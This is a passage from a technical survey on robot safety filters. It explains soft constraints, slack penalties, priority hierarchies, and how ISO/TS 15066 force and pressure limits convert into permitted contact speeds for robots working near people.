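| 0.4 | 0.386 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.8 | 0.322 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 1 | 0.3 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 10 | 0.136 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 100 | 0.104 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

The difference comes from the size of the penalty on the first small violation. At 0.1 m/s, going faster by a small $\varepsilon$ reduces the tracking cost by about $0.8\varepsilon$. The squared penalty adds $w\varepsilon^2$, which is less than this reduction if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The linear penalty adds $\lambda\varepsilon$, which is at least as large as the reduction once $\lambda \geq 0.8$.

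A squared penalty is reasonable if the person wants a compromise between speed and comfort. Designers also use it for limits that people have stated, as in a caregiving robot described later, but the robot will then exceed the limit slightly whenever the nominal controller outputs a higher speed. Both penalties are the same for all speeds below the cap, so neither makes the arm move at 0.05 m/s rather than 0.1 m/s.

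### When a penalty is exact

A penalty is exact if the softened problem has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution. Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, state the general result for a problem of the form

$$\min_{z \in Q} f(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(z) \leq 0, \quad j = 1,\dots,r,$$

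where the objective $f$, the constraint functions $g_j$ and the set $Q$ are all convex. An optimal solution must exist, and so must a Lagrange multiplier $\mu_j$ for each constraint. The multiplier measures how fast the best achievable cost falls as the designer relaxes that constraint. (The theorem also requires strong duality, a technical condition that quadratic programs with a solution satisfy.)

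The soft version of the problem replaces each constraint with $g_j(z) \leq \delta_j$, where $\delta_j \geq 0$, and adds $\lambda\sum_j\delta_j$ to the objective. If $\lambda$ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier, the optimal value stays the same. If it is strictly larger, the solutions are the same too. Adding a squared term to the linear one doesn't change this, but a squared term alone is not enough.

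For the arm, the multiplier is 0.8, the slope of the tracking cost at the cap. It depends on the speed the nominal controller proposes, and rises to 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 if the controller proposes 1 m/s. If a designer had tuned $\lambda$ to 1 at the lower proposed speed, the hand would then approach at 0.5 m/s, five times the preferred limit. *Deep FlexQP* (2025) notes that when the weight is too small, the violation is proportional to the difference between the multiplier and the weight. Here the violation is half that difference.

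Jerez and colleagues point out that the largest multiplier over all possible states is usually unknown in advance, so engineers tune the weight by trial. For this arm, the calculation is easy. If the nominal controller can never command more than 1 m/s, $\lambda = 1.8$ is always enough. *Deep FlexQP* trains a neural network to choose weights during the computation, and the training penalises weights below the multipliers.

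When the hard problem has no solution, the size of the weight affects how well the solver works numerically, according to *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024), so a very large weight may not be a safe way to avoid the problem. Solving time also matters. Morton and colleagues want an answer within a millisecond, but a separate slack variable for every constraint makes the optimization problem much larger. Their solver eliminates the slack variables algebraically and usually needs only microseconds. On infeasible problems, it was up to 40 times faster than the best alternatives.

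Exactness applies only to one optimisation problem at one moment, so the solution may still take the robot to a state from which it can no longer meet the constraint. An exact penalty on a badly chosen barrier function therefore fails in the same way as the hard filter. If the arm's filter doesn't account for stopping distance, for example, the hand approaches too fast to stop in time, and the slack becomes positive just before a collision.

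### What a relaxed barrier still guarantees

A relaxed barrier supports a proof if the slack has an upper limit. Suppose $\delta$ never exceeds $s$, so that $\dot h \geq -\alpha h - s$, and define $k = h + s/\alpha$. Then

$$\dot k = \dot h \geq -\alpha h - s = -\alpha k.$$

This is the ordinary barrier condition for $k$. If $k$ is non-negative at the start, it stays non-negative, which means

$$h(t) \geq -\frac{s}{\alpha} \quad \text{for all } t \geq 0.$$

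For the arm with $\alpha = 2$ per second, 0.1 m/s of slack permits at most 0.05 m of violation, so the hand stays at least 0.15 m from the person instead of 0.2 m. If the slack lasts only 0.25 s and the hand starts at the 0.2 m limit, the violation is at most 0.02 m. Once the slack returns to zero, the condition makes the violation shrink again.

Capping the slack at $s$ is the same as placing a hard barrier a distance $s/\alpha$ behind the soft one. For example, the relaxed speed limit $2(p - 0.2) + 0.1$ equals $2(p - 0.15)$, the limit for a clearance of 0.15 m. But this hard barrier can make the problem infeasible again. Unless the designer can prove that the capped constraints never conflict, they have to choose between guaranteeing a maximum violation and guaranteeing that the solver always returns a command.

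*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) builds two boundaries into a single barrier function. The function is zero at the desired boundary and −1 at the catastrophic boundary behind it. For the arm, the desired boundary would be a gap of 0.2 m and the catastrophic boundary would be contact. In a simulation of an object moving towards a wall, the controller pushed back harder near the wall than an ordinary barrier controller did. It also returned the object to safety faster, without a collision.

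Without a cap on slack, the inequality alone guarantees nothing. A robot hand on the 0.2 m line can continue towards the person at 0.5 m/s, because $\delta = 0.5$ m/s satisfies the relaxed condition. Any bound on the slack has to come from the penalty and from limits on the nominal controller's commands.

For one motionless person and a squared penalty, it is possible to work out such a bound. The filter minimises $(v - 0.5)^2 + w\delta^2$ subject to $v \leq \alpha h + \delta$, and near the line the result is

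$$v = \frac{0.5 + w\alpha h}{1 + w}.$$

The hand comes to rest where the numerator is zero, at $h = -0.5/(w\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $w = 10$, it stops 2.5 cm past the line, 17.5 cm from the person. With $w = 1$, it would stop 25 cm past the line, but the person is 20 cm behind the line, so the hand hits them at 0.05 m/s. No other constraint conflicts with the barrier here, and the robot could have stopped in time. With a linear penalty and $\lambda \geq 1$, the hand would not have crossed the line.

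*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) deliberately uses a squared penalty of this kind, and notes that a smaller weight allows larger relaxations that favor performance. The framework also monitors the slack while the car drives and uses it to adjust the balance between performance and safety. Monitoring slack is also useful in a filter with an exact penalty, where positive slack means that the hard constraints cannot all hold at that moment.

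When constraints conflict, no penalty can limit the slack. The speeds required by the face and palm constraints differ by 0.4 m/s, so their two slack variables must add up to at least 0.4 m/s whatever the penalty weights. If one constraint takes all the slack for long enough, its permitted violation is 0.4/2 = 0.2 m, the whole clearance. The conflict grows when people move faster, so a useful bound requires an assumption about how fast they can move.

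### Getting back after a violation

A violation may be tolerable if the robot is certain to correct it. The ordinary barrier condition brings the robot back, as it did when the person leaned towards the arm, provided the motors can deliver what the condition requires. Control theorists study bounded violations like the one above under the name input-to-state safety. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) builds on this work.

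Predictive safety filters, which search for a safe plan in every cycle, don't recover automatically. If an unexpected push takes the robot to a state with no valid plan, the search fails and the filter has no command to send. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) first considers a simple two-stage fix. The filter computes the smallest slacks for which a plan exists, then holds those slacks fixed and looks for the command nearest to the nominal one. Whenever a plan without slack exists, this gives the same command as the hard filter.

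The simple fix always returns a command, but it may never bring the robot back within its constraints. Suppose the current plan contains a violation a few steps ahead. In the next cycle, the filter can follow the rest of the same plan, with the same total slack. The problem doesn't require the total to decrease, so each new plan may postpone recovery again.

Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this with two changes. If $c(x) \leq 0$ expresses the state constraints (for the arm, $c = 0.2 - p$), their filter computes

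$$S(x) = \min\ \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \lVert \xi_i \rVert + M\,\xi_N \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x_i) \leq -\Delta_i + \xi_i, \quad c_{\text{end}}(x_N) \leq \xi_N,$$

where $\xi_i \geq 0$ is the slack at step $i$ of the plan and the commands must respect the motor limits. The numbers $\Delta_i$ start at zero and increase along the plan, so the constraints are stricter for later steps. Suppose they grow by 0.5 mm per step, and the plan needs 10 mm of slack at step 8. One cycle later, the same moment is step 7, where the limit is 0.5 mm looser, so the same motion needs only 9.5 mm. The total slack now falls even if the filter finds no better plan.

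The second change deals with plans that cannot reach the terminal set in time. The function $c_{\text{end}}$, which is at most zero in the terminal set, must be a barrier function, and outside that set some command must always be able to reduce it. Extending the plan by one such command then reduces the final slack $\xi_N$, and the weight $M$ must be large enough for this reduction to outweigh any new violation.

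By the theorem, $S$ then acts as a barrier function for the whole robot, with the opposite sign to $h$. It is zero where a plan without slack exists and positive elsewhere. The robot converges to the set of states where $S$ is zero from any state in a region around that set. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that no further disturbance occurs during the recovery. Under these assumptions, $S$ keeps falling until it reaches zero. Since $S$ includes the current violation, the violation can never exceed the starting value of $S$. But $S$ adds up the slack over the whole plan, and its starting value may be larger than the arm's 20 cm of clearance. In that case, the bound doesn't rule out the robot touching the person before it retreats.

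Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method in two simulations. In one, a car with a target speed of 5 m/s had to stay within 2 m of the centre line and within 45 degrees of the line's direction. The filter planned 2.5 seconds ahead, in 50 steps of 0.05 seconds. The car started from extreme points of the region the theorem covers and recovered every time. The other simulation, of a small linear system that is unstable without control, had the same result.

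The slacks depend only on the current state, so the filter can compute them while the nominal controller is still computing its proposed input. Wabersich and Zeilinger also suggest training a neural network to approximate $S$ if the optimisation is too slow, although the network would need the same verification as any learned barrier function.

*Robust Closed-Form Control for MIMO Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that a controller with both hard and soft constraints respects the soft ones whenever they are compatible with the hard ones, and restores them in finite time after a conflict ends permanently. The theorem of Wabersich and Zeilinger guarantees only convergence. A designer can shorten the recovery by increasing one parameter.

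### Weights and strict priorities

When constraints conflict, the filter needs a way to determine which one to relax. The simplest is to give each slack variable its own weight. Morton and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot that an approaching obstacle has driven into a corner. The robot collides with the obstacle if the wall constraints have the larger weight, and leaves its workspace if the obstacle constraint does. The solver returns a command in both cases, but the designer has to know which outcome is better.

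The shape of the penalty also affects which constraints are violated and by how much. According to *Efficient ADMM for Soft-Constrained Quadratic Programs via Generalized Slack Projections* (2026), squared penalties spread small violations over many constraints, while a peak penalty counts only the largest violation. Morton and colleagues add that a squared penalty can even cause violations of constraints that were not part of the conflict. A linear penalty with large enough weights relaxes only constraints that cannot all be satisfied at once.

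We assume the nominal controller commands zero speed for the arm between the face and the palm. Positive speeds are towards the face, and the slack is the amount by which each barrier condition fails.

| Rule | Speed | Slack for the face | Slack for the palm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, weight 10 for each | 0 | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Squared, 100 for the face and 10 for the palm | −0.16 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
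| Linear, 2 for the face and 1 for the palm | −0.2 m/s | 0 | 0.4 m/s |
| Linear, as above, with two more constraints of weight 1 beside the palm | 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0 |
| Strict priority for the face | −0.2 m/s | 0 | 0.4 m/s |

The face's constraint never holds exactly with squared penalties, but it does with linear ones until the designer adds constraints for the wrist and forearm at the same distance as the palm. The palm, wrist and forearm constraints each have half the weight of the face's, but together they outweigh it, and the robot moves towards the face. The designer could raise the face's weight, but would have to check it again after adding each new constraint.

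Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, argue that weights in a single problem cannot strictly enforce the relative importance of tasks. They instead use a hierarchy of quadratic programs, a method originally developed for controlling a humanoid robot. The filter first finds all commands that satisfy the strict constraints, then selects those that best serve the most important soft task. It fixes that result as a new constraint and optimises the next task among the remaining commands. Lower-priority tasks can therefore never worsen the result for a higher-priority one, however many there are.

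In the example, the top level minimises the face's slack, which is zero for any retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster. The next level minimises the palm's slack, which gives the slowest of these retreats, 0.2 m/s. Adding the wrist and the forearm at the lower level does not change this result.

### Protecting the head before the hand

*Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Maithani, Arab and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of ordering to a real robot. A depth camera tracked a person's head and hand 60 times a second while a seven-joint arm followed a set path. The filter kept the head's barrier condition and the arm's speed limits as hard constraints, and gave the hand's barrier condition a slack variable with a squared penalty of weight $\beta$.

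The two levels need only one quadratic program, because slack on the hand's constraint cannot relax the head's. Maithani and colleagues prove that the softened problem has a solution whenever the original one does, and that its solution approaches the original one as $\beta$ grows. Their feasibility result covers only cases that are solvable without slack. More generally, the form of the problem guarantees that a command exists whenever the head's constraint and the speed limits are compatible, because slack can absorb any violation of the hand's constraint. If the head moves towards the arm faster than the arm can retreat, there is still no solution.

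The team recorded 40 runs, ten for each of four paths. The arm consistently avoided the head. It moved away quickly from a fast-approaching hand, but a slow hand could touch it. Maithani and colleagues consider this behavior suitable for collaboration. It is also necessary for handing over a cup, because a strict clearance around the person's hand would prevent the handover.

The hand's slack became positive in every run, with peaks between about 0.2 and 1 m/s. Because the penalty is squared, some of this slack may have helped the robot follow the path rather than protect the head. At $\alpha = 2$ per second, even a sustained slack of 0.2 m/s would permit a 10 cm violation of the hand constraint. The experiment therefore supports the claim about the head but gives no minimum distance for the hand.

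A simpler simulation with two balls approaching an arm shows how a cap on the slack would help. The cap controlled how close the arm came to the less important ball, and if it was too high, the arm could hit that ball. This agrees with the bound $s/\alpha$.

Maithani and colleagues also simulated three approaching balls of different importance, with ten runs at each of three difficulty levels. With equal hard constraints, the arm sometimes violated the constraint for an important ball. With the prioritised filter, it always avoided the most important ball and violated only the constraints for the other two. At the hardest level, however, the prioritised filter raised the average tracking error from 0.40 to 0.70.

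Only the most important ball had strict priority. The constraints for the other two had squared penalties, with weights of 500 and 250, and the filter relaxed both constraints at some point in 28 of the 30 runs. With these weights, the filter tends to protect the second ball more than the third, but this isn't guaranteed.

Strict priority also has a weakness, because it can't relax a higher-priority constraint even slightly to help a lower one. In the example with the face and the palm, the top constraint requires 20 cm of clearance, much more than is needed to avoid contact. If the person keeps moving at the same speed, the retreating robot hits the palm after just under half a second, while the face is still about 22 cm away. If the robot had stayed still, it would have been 11 cm from both at that moment.

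The designer can avoid this by ranking the possible harms instead of the body parts. Contact with the face would rank first and contact with the palm second, and the extra clearance for each would rank lower. With the barriers moved to the points of contact, the constraints at first allow each gap to shrink at up to 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 m/s. The robot can then move at any speed from retreating at 0.2 m/s to advancing at 0.2 m/s, so the two most important constraints no longer conflict. They will conflict later if the person doesn't stop, but the robot has gained about a third of a second.

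### An energy limit that can give way

Luo and colleagues applied their hierarchy to a robot arm with a handle that a person holds, for example during rehabilitation. The designer wants the arm to feel exactly like a spring pulling the handle towards a target position, and also wants to limit the arm's kinetic energy, which a later section discusses as a measure of harm.

The two aims need not conflict, because the arm has seven joints and can move its elbow while the handle stays still. An ordinary barrier filter makes the smallest overall change to the joint torques, which may alter the force at the handle considerably. The hierarchy can instead set the behaviour at the handle first, then use the elbow to reduce the energy.

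Luo and colleagues treat the energy limit as soft because its correct value depends on the situation and on the person. They add a slack variable directly to the limit, which becomes $K \leq K_{\max} + \delta$, where $K$ is the kinetic energy and $\delta$ is the permitted excess in joules. Joint limits, torque limits and collision avoidance remain strict.

In the first experiment, the target position suddenly jumped by 0.2 m, which stored 4 joules in the virtual spring. An ordinary filter with a hard energy limit kept the energy within its bound throughout, but changed the force at the handle. The hierarchy gave the handle top priority, and the force there matched the intended force exactly. The elbow's motion changed a lot, and the filter raised the energy limit when necessary.

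The second experiment compared both orderings. A simulated force of up to 25 newtons pushed and pulled the handle 0.6 times a second. When the energy limit had priority, the filter never exceeded it to improve the handle's behaviour. When the handle's behaviour had priority, it stayed closer to what was intended, but the filter relaxed the energy limit to a limited extent.

If the energy limit has priority over the handle's behaviour, the filter exceeds the limit only when no command can meet both the limit and the strict constraints. With this ordering, the handle may feel stiffer or looser than the designer intended, which could matter in rehabilitation. If the handle's behaviour has priority, the filter preserves it as far as the strict constraints allow, but the energy has no guaranteed maximum. The filter chooses the smallest excess available in each cycle, but a stronger push or a different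 posture may require a larger excess than the experiment did. A designer who knows an energy that the arm must never exceed can add it as a strict constraint, set higher than the soft limit.

Both orderings fail if the strict constraints conflict, because no command then satisfies the first level. Luo and colleagues suggest helping the person avoid such situations, for example with guidance through a virtual-reality headset. A robot that hands cups to strangers needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the solver, such as braking to a stop.

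## Gentleness as a limit on force and energy

The limit on kinetic energy in the rehabilitation experiment is one way to replace a word like "gentle" with a number. The designer has to find a quantity that comes close to what people mean by gentle and check that a filter can control it.

### Five candidates

| Quantity | Definition | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force (N) | How hard the robot pushes on what it touches | The load on a body part as a whole | Whether the push comes from a flat surface or a corner |
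| Pressure (N/cm²) | Force divided by the area of contact | Local pain from edges and points | A broad, heavy push that squeezes a limb |
| Kinetic energy (J) | Half the robot's moving mass times its speed squared | How much damage the motion could do | Where the energy goes, and how fast |
| Speed at contact (m/s) | How fast the hand and the person approach each other at first touch | The part of a collision that a controller can most easily set in advance | The weight of the robot and the hardness of the body part |
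| Jerk (m/s³) | How fast the acceleration changes | Smoothness, and so some of the spilled coffee | Any collision at the end of a smooth motion |

Force and pressure need separate limits. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* gives ISO's limits for the face as 65 N and 110 N/cm². A cup that pushes against a cheek with 65 N exerts about 16 N/cm² through 4 cm² of its side, but 130 N/cm² through 0.5 cm² of its rim, which is over the pressure limit.

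Energy alone is also an incomplete measure of harm. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) compares a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy. The needle causes sharp pain, while the ball causes dull pain or none. Energy is more useful for predicting severe injury. In tests on skull bone, the energy needed to cause a fracture varied less with loading speed than the peak force did. But most of these data come from cadavers, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents, and there is little data on mild injuries in living people.

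Some controllers limit energy with a virtual tank, a running count of how much energy the controller may still put into the robot's motion. Commands that add energy to the motion drain the tank, and once it is empty the controller can add no more. Zanella and colleagues warn that if a designer fills the tank generously to keep the task from stalling, the limit has no practical effect. Even a well-chosen energy limit allows the robot to release all of its energy very quickly, so some researchers also limit power, the rate at which energy flows.

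### Limits for each part of the body

The best-known limits for contact between robots and people come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. It lists 29 places on the body and gives limits for force and pressure. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that these limits are meant to keep unintended contact from causing anything worse than the onset of pain.

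The specification distinguishes two kinds of contact. In a quasi-static contact, the robot can trap the body part, for example by pressing a hand against a table. In a transient contact, the body part can recoil. People tolerate a short knock better than a sustained squeeze, so the transient limits are at least twice as high.

These limits are now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, *Robotics*. Clause 5.14.6 covers power and force limiting, the mode of operation in which contact may occur. The standard's contents list shows the contact limits in Annex M and the validation of applications that rely on them in Annex N. Annex M is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance, not requirements. ISO said in 2016 that it expected the values to change, but Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition adopted them unchanged.

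The new edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be safe for collaboration. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, for example, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot is still acceptable if it handles a knife. The standard covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults and public access is restricted or prohibited, so a robot that hands a cup to a hospital patient is outside its scope.

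The evidence for these limits is thinner than their precision suggests. Zanella and colleagues trace them to earlier German recommendations and to a University of Mainz study that measured when slow pressure began to hurt 100 healthy adults. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, describe the basis as a literature survey and say nobody had verified the limits in experiments with human subjects. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the Mainz study did not test impacts, and ISO obtained the transient limits by scaling up the limits for slow pressure.

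Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, has since tested more than 100 volunteers, using a pendulum for impacts and a pressing device for pinching. Behrens and Zimmermann used the results to calculate the stiffness of each body part. The calculations below use their figures, which they propose as replacements for ISO's.

### From a force limit to a contact speed

A robot cannot directly control the force of a collision, but it can control its speed beforehand. ISO relates speed to force with a model of two masses and a spring. The robot has an effective mass $m_R$, the part of its mass that takes part in the collision, and the body part it hits has an effective mass $m_H$. The flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness $k$. The masses approach each other at speed $v$.

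The force is greatest when the flesh is most compressed. At that moment, both masses move at the same speed, which conservation of momentum fixes at

$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\,v$$

if the body part was at rest. The kinetic energy that has gone into the spring by then is

$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R + m_H)v_*^2 = \tfrac12\,\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

The quantity $\mu$ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ stores the energy $F^2/(2k)$. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives

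$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

Here $F$ is the largest permitted force in newtons, $k$ is the stiffness in newtons per metre, $\mu$ is the reduced mass in kilograms, and $v$ is the highest permitted contact speed in metres per second.

Earlier derivations assume that the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because any bounce happens after the force has peaked.

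Suppose the arm's moving parts weigh 12 kg and the cup 0.5 kg. ISO estimates the robot's effective mass as half the moving mass plus the load, so $m_R = 6.5$ kg. For a forearm, ISO uses $m_H = 2$ kg, which includes some of the upper arm and shoulder. The reduced mass is then 1.53 kg. Behrens and Zimmermann give the forearm muscle a transient force limit of 170 N and a stiffness of 20.9 N/mm, or 20,900 N/m. The permitted contact speed is

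$$v = \frac{170}{\sqrt{1.53 \times 20{,}900}} \approx 0.95 \text{ m/s}.$$

At this speed, the robot carries 2.9 joules of kinetic energy, but only 0.69 joules go into compressing the forearm. Some designers require the robot's total kinetic energy to stay below what the flesh can absorb. Zanella and colleagues point out that this rule treats the body part as immovable. The rule would lower the permitted speed for the arm to 0.46 m/s.

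The lower speed is right if the forearm is resting against a wall and cannot recoil, because $m_H$ is then infinite and $\mu$ equals $m_R$. Because the robot might also keep pressing, Zanella and colleagues recommend the quasi-static force limit for this case. If that limit is half the transient one, the speed falls to 0.23 m/s. They criticise ISO for changing the force limit but not the masses when a body part is trapped.

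The permitted speed varies widely between body parts. The table uses the measured transient limits and assumes that a 6.5 kg robot hits a body part that cannot recoil.

| Body part | Force limit | Stiffness | Permitted contact speed | Time until the force peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 N | 233 N/mm | 0.11 m/s | 8 ms |
| Temple | 80 N | 36 N/mm | 0.17 m/s | 21 ms |
| Forearm muscle | 170 N | 21 N/mm | 0.46 m/s | 28 ms |
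| Palm | 360 N | 52 N/mm | 0.62 m/s | 18 ms |
| Abdominal muscle | 80 N | 1.7 N/mm | 0.76 m/s | 97 ms |

The temple and the abdomen have the same force limit, but the abdomen gives way so easily that the robot can hit it more than four times as fast. A single speed limit for the whole body would therefore have to be low enough for the forehead.

The robot's effective mass is also uncertain, because it depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. ISO's estimate is often too cautious, but in some postures it is too low. If the true value were 10 kg instead of 6.5 kg, the permitted speed for the trapped forearm would fall from 0.46 to 0.37 m/s. For a forearm that can recoil, it would fall only from 0.95 to 0.91 m/s, because $\mu$ depends mostly on the lighter of the two masses.

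The spring model gives a slightly conservative speed limit for the forearm. In the tests, the muscle was soft up to about 42 N, then reached its full stiffness of 20.9 N/mm. Including this soft range in the model raises the permitted speed from 0.95 to about 1.02 m/s.

### Why contact is harder to filter than distance

Limiting the force directly, without the conversion, does not restrict the robot before contact. Suppose the barrier function is $h = F_{\max} - F$. While the hand moves through free space, $F$ is zero and $h$ stays at $F_{\max}$. The barrier condition $\dot h \geq -\alpha h$ then permits every command, including one that drives the hand towards the person at full speed.

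After contact, $h$ falls at the rate $kv$. Behrens and Zimmermann assign a spring of 75 N/mm to the palm and the back of the hand in devices for measuring collisions. (A rubber layer lowers the device's overall stiffness to about 48 N/mm, close to the measured values.) With $k = 75$ N/mm, if the robot presses on at 0.25 m/s, the force grows by about 19 N in 1 ms and 188 N in 10 ms. The force limit for the back of the hand is 250 N. With $\alpha = 4$ per second, the barrier condition would permit a speed of only 13 mm/s at the moment of contact, and the robot is moving 19 times faster than that.

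Once the robot hits a person, its motors can do little to reduce the force. If the person's hand is lying on a table, the flesh stops the 6.5 kg robot within 15 ms and 2.3 mm, and the force peaks at about 175 N. In that time, full braking at 2 m/s² removes only 0.03 m/s of the robot's speed, and a filter that runs every 10 ms can send only one or two commands.

Collision detection has the same limitation. The sheltered-workshop study limited the torque at its robot's joints to 25 newton metres. At a reach of 0.8 m, this corresponds to 31 N, which the study compares with the 65 N limit for the face. That comparison works for a slow push, but in a fast collision the force keeps rising past the threshold until the robot reacts. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* used a more reliable procedure. It set a similar stopping threshold and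 then measured the actual collision forces with a gauge, because the relation between speed and force depends on the tool and the robot's posture.

The filter must therefore act before contact, which the contact-speed formula makes possible. Let $v_c$ be the permitted contact speed. The failure set now contains the states in which the hand reaches the person faster than $v_c$. With braking of 2 m/s², an approaching hand can avoid these states if

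$$p \geq \frac{v^2 - v_c^2}{4}.$$

At 1 m/s, the arm needed a gap of 0.25 m to avoid contact altogether. If it may touch a trapped forearm at 0.46 m/s, it needs 0.20 m, and for a forearm that can recoil, 0.02 m. For the forehead, the required gap is still almost 0.25 m, so near the face a force limit gives the robot hardly any more freedom than a ban on contact. (A moving person adds to the contact speed, and after contact the robot must also stop pushing.)

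This method requires a stiffness value in advance, which is hard to choose correctly. The forehead is about eleven times as stiff as the forearm muscle, and a robot using the value for one may hit the other. Stiffness also depends on speed. In the volunteer tests, flesh was softer when the device pressed slowly, so a robot that measures stiffness this way will underestimate the force of an impact.

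*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tasks such as polishing, inserting parts and massage, describes a further mathematical difficulty. The equations of motion change abruptly when a robot goes from free motion to impact, and again between sticking and sliding. In models with rigid bodies, the velocity itself jumps at impact. A barrier function that is valid for one set of equations often fails for the next, so the robot may need a separate certificate for each. The point at which sliding begins depends on friction, which may differ between a dry sleeve and a wet hand. Force limits can also involve higher derivatives of the robot's position than distance limits do, which makes a barrier function harder to construct.

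### Force limits on soft robots

Two research teams have nevertheless built barrier filters for contact force. Both used robots made of soft material, which exert less force on contact than rigid ones but can still exert too much.

Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions*, used an arm with two air-powered segments, each 12 cm long, which bends within a plane. It pushes against a flexible plastic sheet that acts as a spring. Because the sheet's position and stiffness are known, the force depends only on how far the tip has pushed the sheet. A force limit therefore becomes a position limit:

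$$F \leq F_{\max} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad n \leq \frac{F_{\max}}{k},$$

where $n$ is the distance by which the tip has displaced the surface. In the simulation, the force limit was about 0.22 N, the weight of 23 grams, and the stiffness about 11 N/m, so the tip could push the surface back by up to 2 cm. The safe set consists of the free space plus this 2 cm strip. Where two surfaces meet at a corner, the method trims the strip, because both surfaces push back there.

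The filter then works much as it does for a distance limit, with air pressures as the commands, and the usual guarantee applies to the force.

Without the filter, the peak force was twice the limit in simulation and 21% above it on the real robot. At the filter's least cautious setting, the force peaked at 95% of the limit in simulation and 91% on the real robot. At the medium setting, the peaks were 58% and 83%. At the most cautious setting, the arm almost never touched the sheet, which satisfies the force limit but would be useless for a task that requires contact.

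The large difference at the medium setting shows how far the model was from the real robot. Dickson and colleagues attribute this partly to slow changes in air pressure, a slow camera and a sheet that did not move exactly as assumed. With very high values of the tuning constants, the arm broke the limit in both simulation and hardware, probably because it moved too far between updates. The filter controls only the tip, and in some tests another part of the arm touched the sheet.

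The experiment is much easier than contact with a person because the sheet is soft. If the camera misjudges the tip's position by 1 mm, the force on the sheet is off by 0.011 N, or 5% of the limit. On a palm with a stiffness of 52 N/mm, the same error changes the force by 52 N.

*Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (Wong, Stölzle and colleagues, 2025) extends the force limit to the robot's whole body. The method divides the robot into a chain of polygons and calculates the distance from each polygon to each obstacle. Its distance formula never overestimates the true distance, so its errors make the filter more cautious. The formula also runs 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as an earlier smooth formula, which can overestimate the distance.

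Their contact model adds damping to the spring. If $d$ is the distance between a polygon and an obstacle, negative when they overlap, the contact force is

$$F = -k\,d - c\,\dot d \quad \text{for } d \leq 0,$$

where $c$ is the damping coefficient. The barrier function is $F_{\max} - F$, the one that gave no warning in free space. Wong and colleagues replace the sharp switch at $d = 0$ with a smooth curve, so that the calculated force already starts to rise shortly before contact. The controller puts its slack variable on the condition for reaching the goal, so the robot gives up progress before it exceeds the force limit.

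In a simulated search-and-rescue task, the robot had to move through a cluttered space. A controller without effective force limits pressed hard against the obstacles, and one that avoided all contact never reached the goal. The controller with a force limit reached the goal and kept the force below the maximum. The simulations were limited to two dimensions and obstacles of known shape. Wong and colleagues plot the forces on a scale from 0 to 1, so readers cannot compare them with the limits for people.

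In another simulation, the robot had to push a ball to a target. A separate barrier function was supposed to keep the tip at the right place on the ball, but the robot briefly violated it during the first contacts. Wong and colleagues say this is expected when contact happens quickly. Although this constraint did not limit force, the violation illustrates how hard it is to enforce any constraint at the moment of impact.

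Neither study tested contact with a person or with an object of unknown stiffness. More broadly, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, finds little formal support for safety in tasks that involve sustained contact. Zhang and colleagues add that the large models that now interpret instructions for robots can help identify a fragile object, but they don't limit the force. Limiting it still requires a compliant controller or a filter downstream of the model.

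### What a force cap leaves out

ISO's limits cap how hard a robot may accidentally bump into a worker. The forearm limit of 170 N is roughly the weight of a 17 kg suitcase. Behrens and Zimmermann set their limits at the 75th percentile of the forces in the volunteer tests. If those forces mark the onset of pain, about three-quarters of the volunteers were already in pain at the limit. A robot that pushed somebody's arm aside with 160 N would comply with ISO's limit without being gentle.

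Lowering the cap to 20 N removes the worst behaviour, but like any threshold, it treats 2 N and 19 N the same. It also doesn't account for how long the hand presses. Zhang and colleagues count comfort, predictability and trust as part of safety around people, none of which is a force. A 2 N touch on the shoulder from a hand that suddenly appears from behind may be more unpleasant than a firm 10 N touch from a hand the person saw coming.

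Many tasks also need a minimum force. To hold an object between two fingers, each finger must press with at least

$$F_{\text{grip}} = \frac{mg}{2\mu_f},$$

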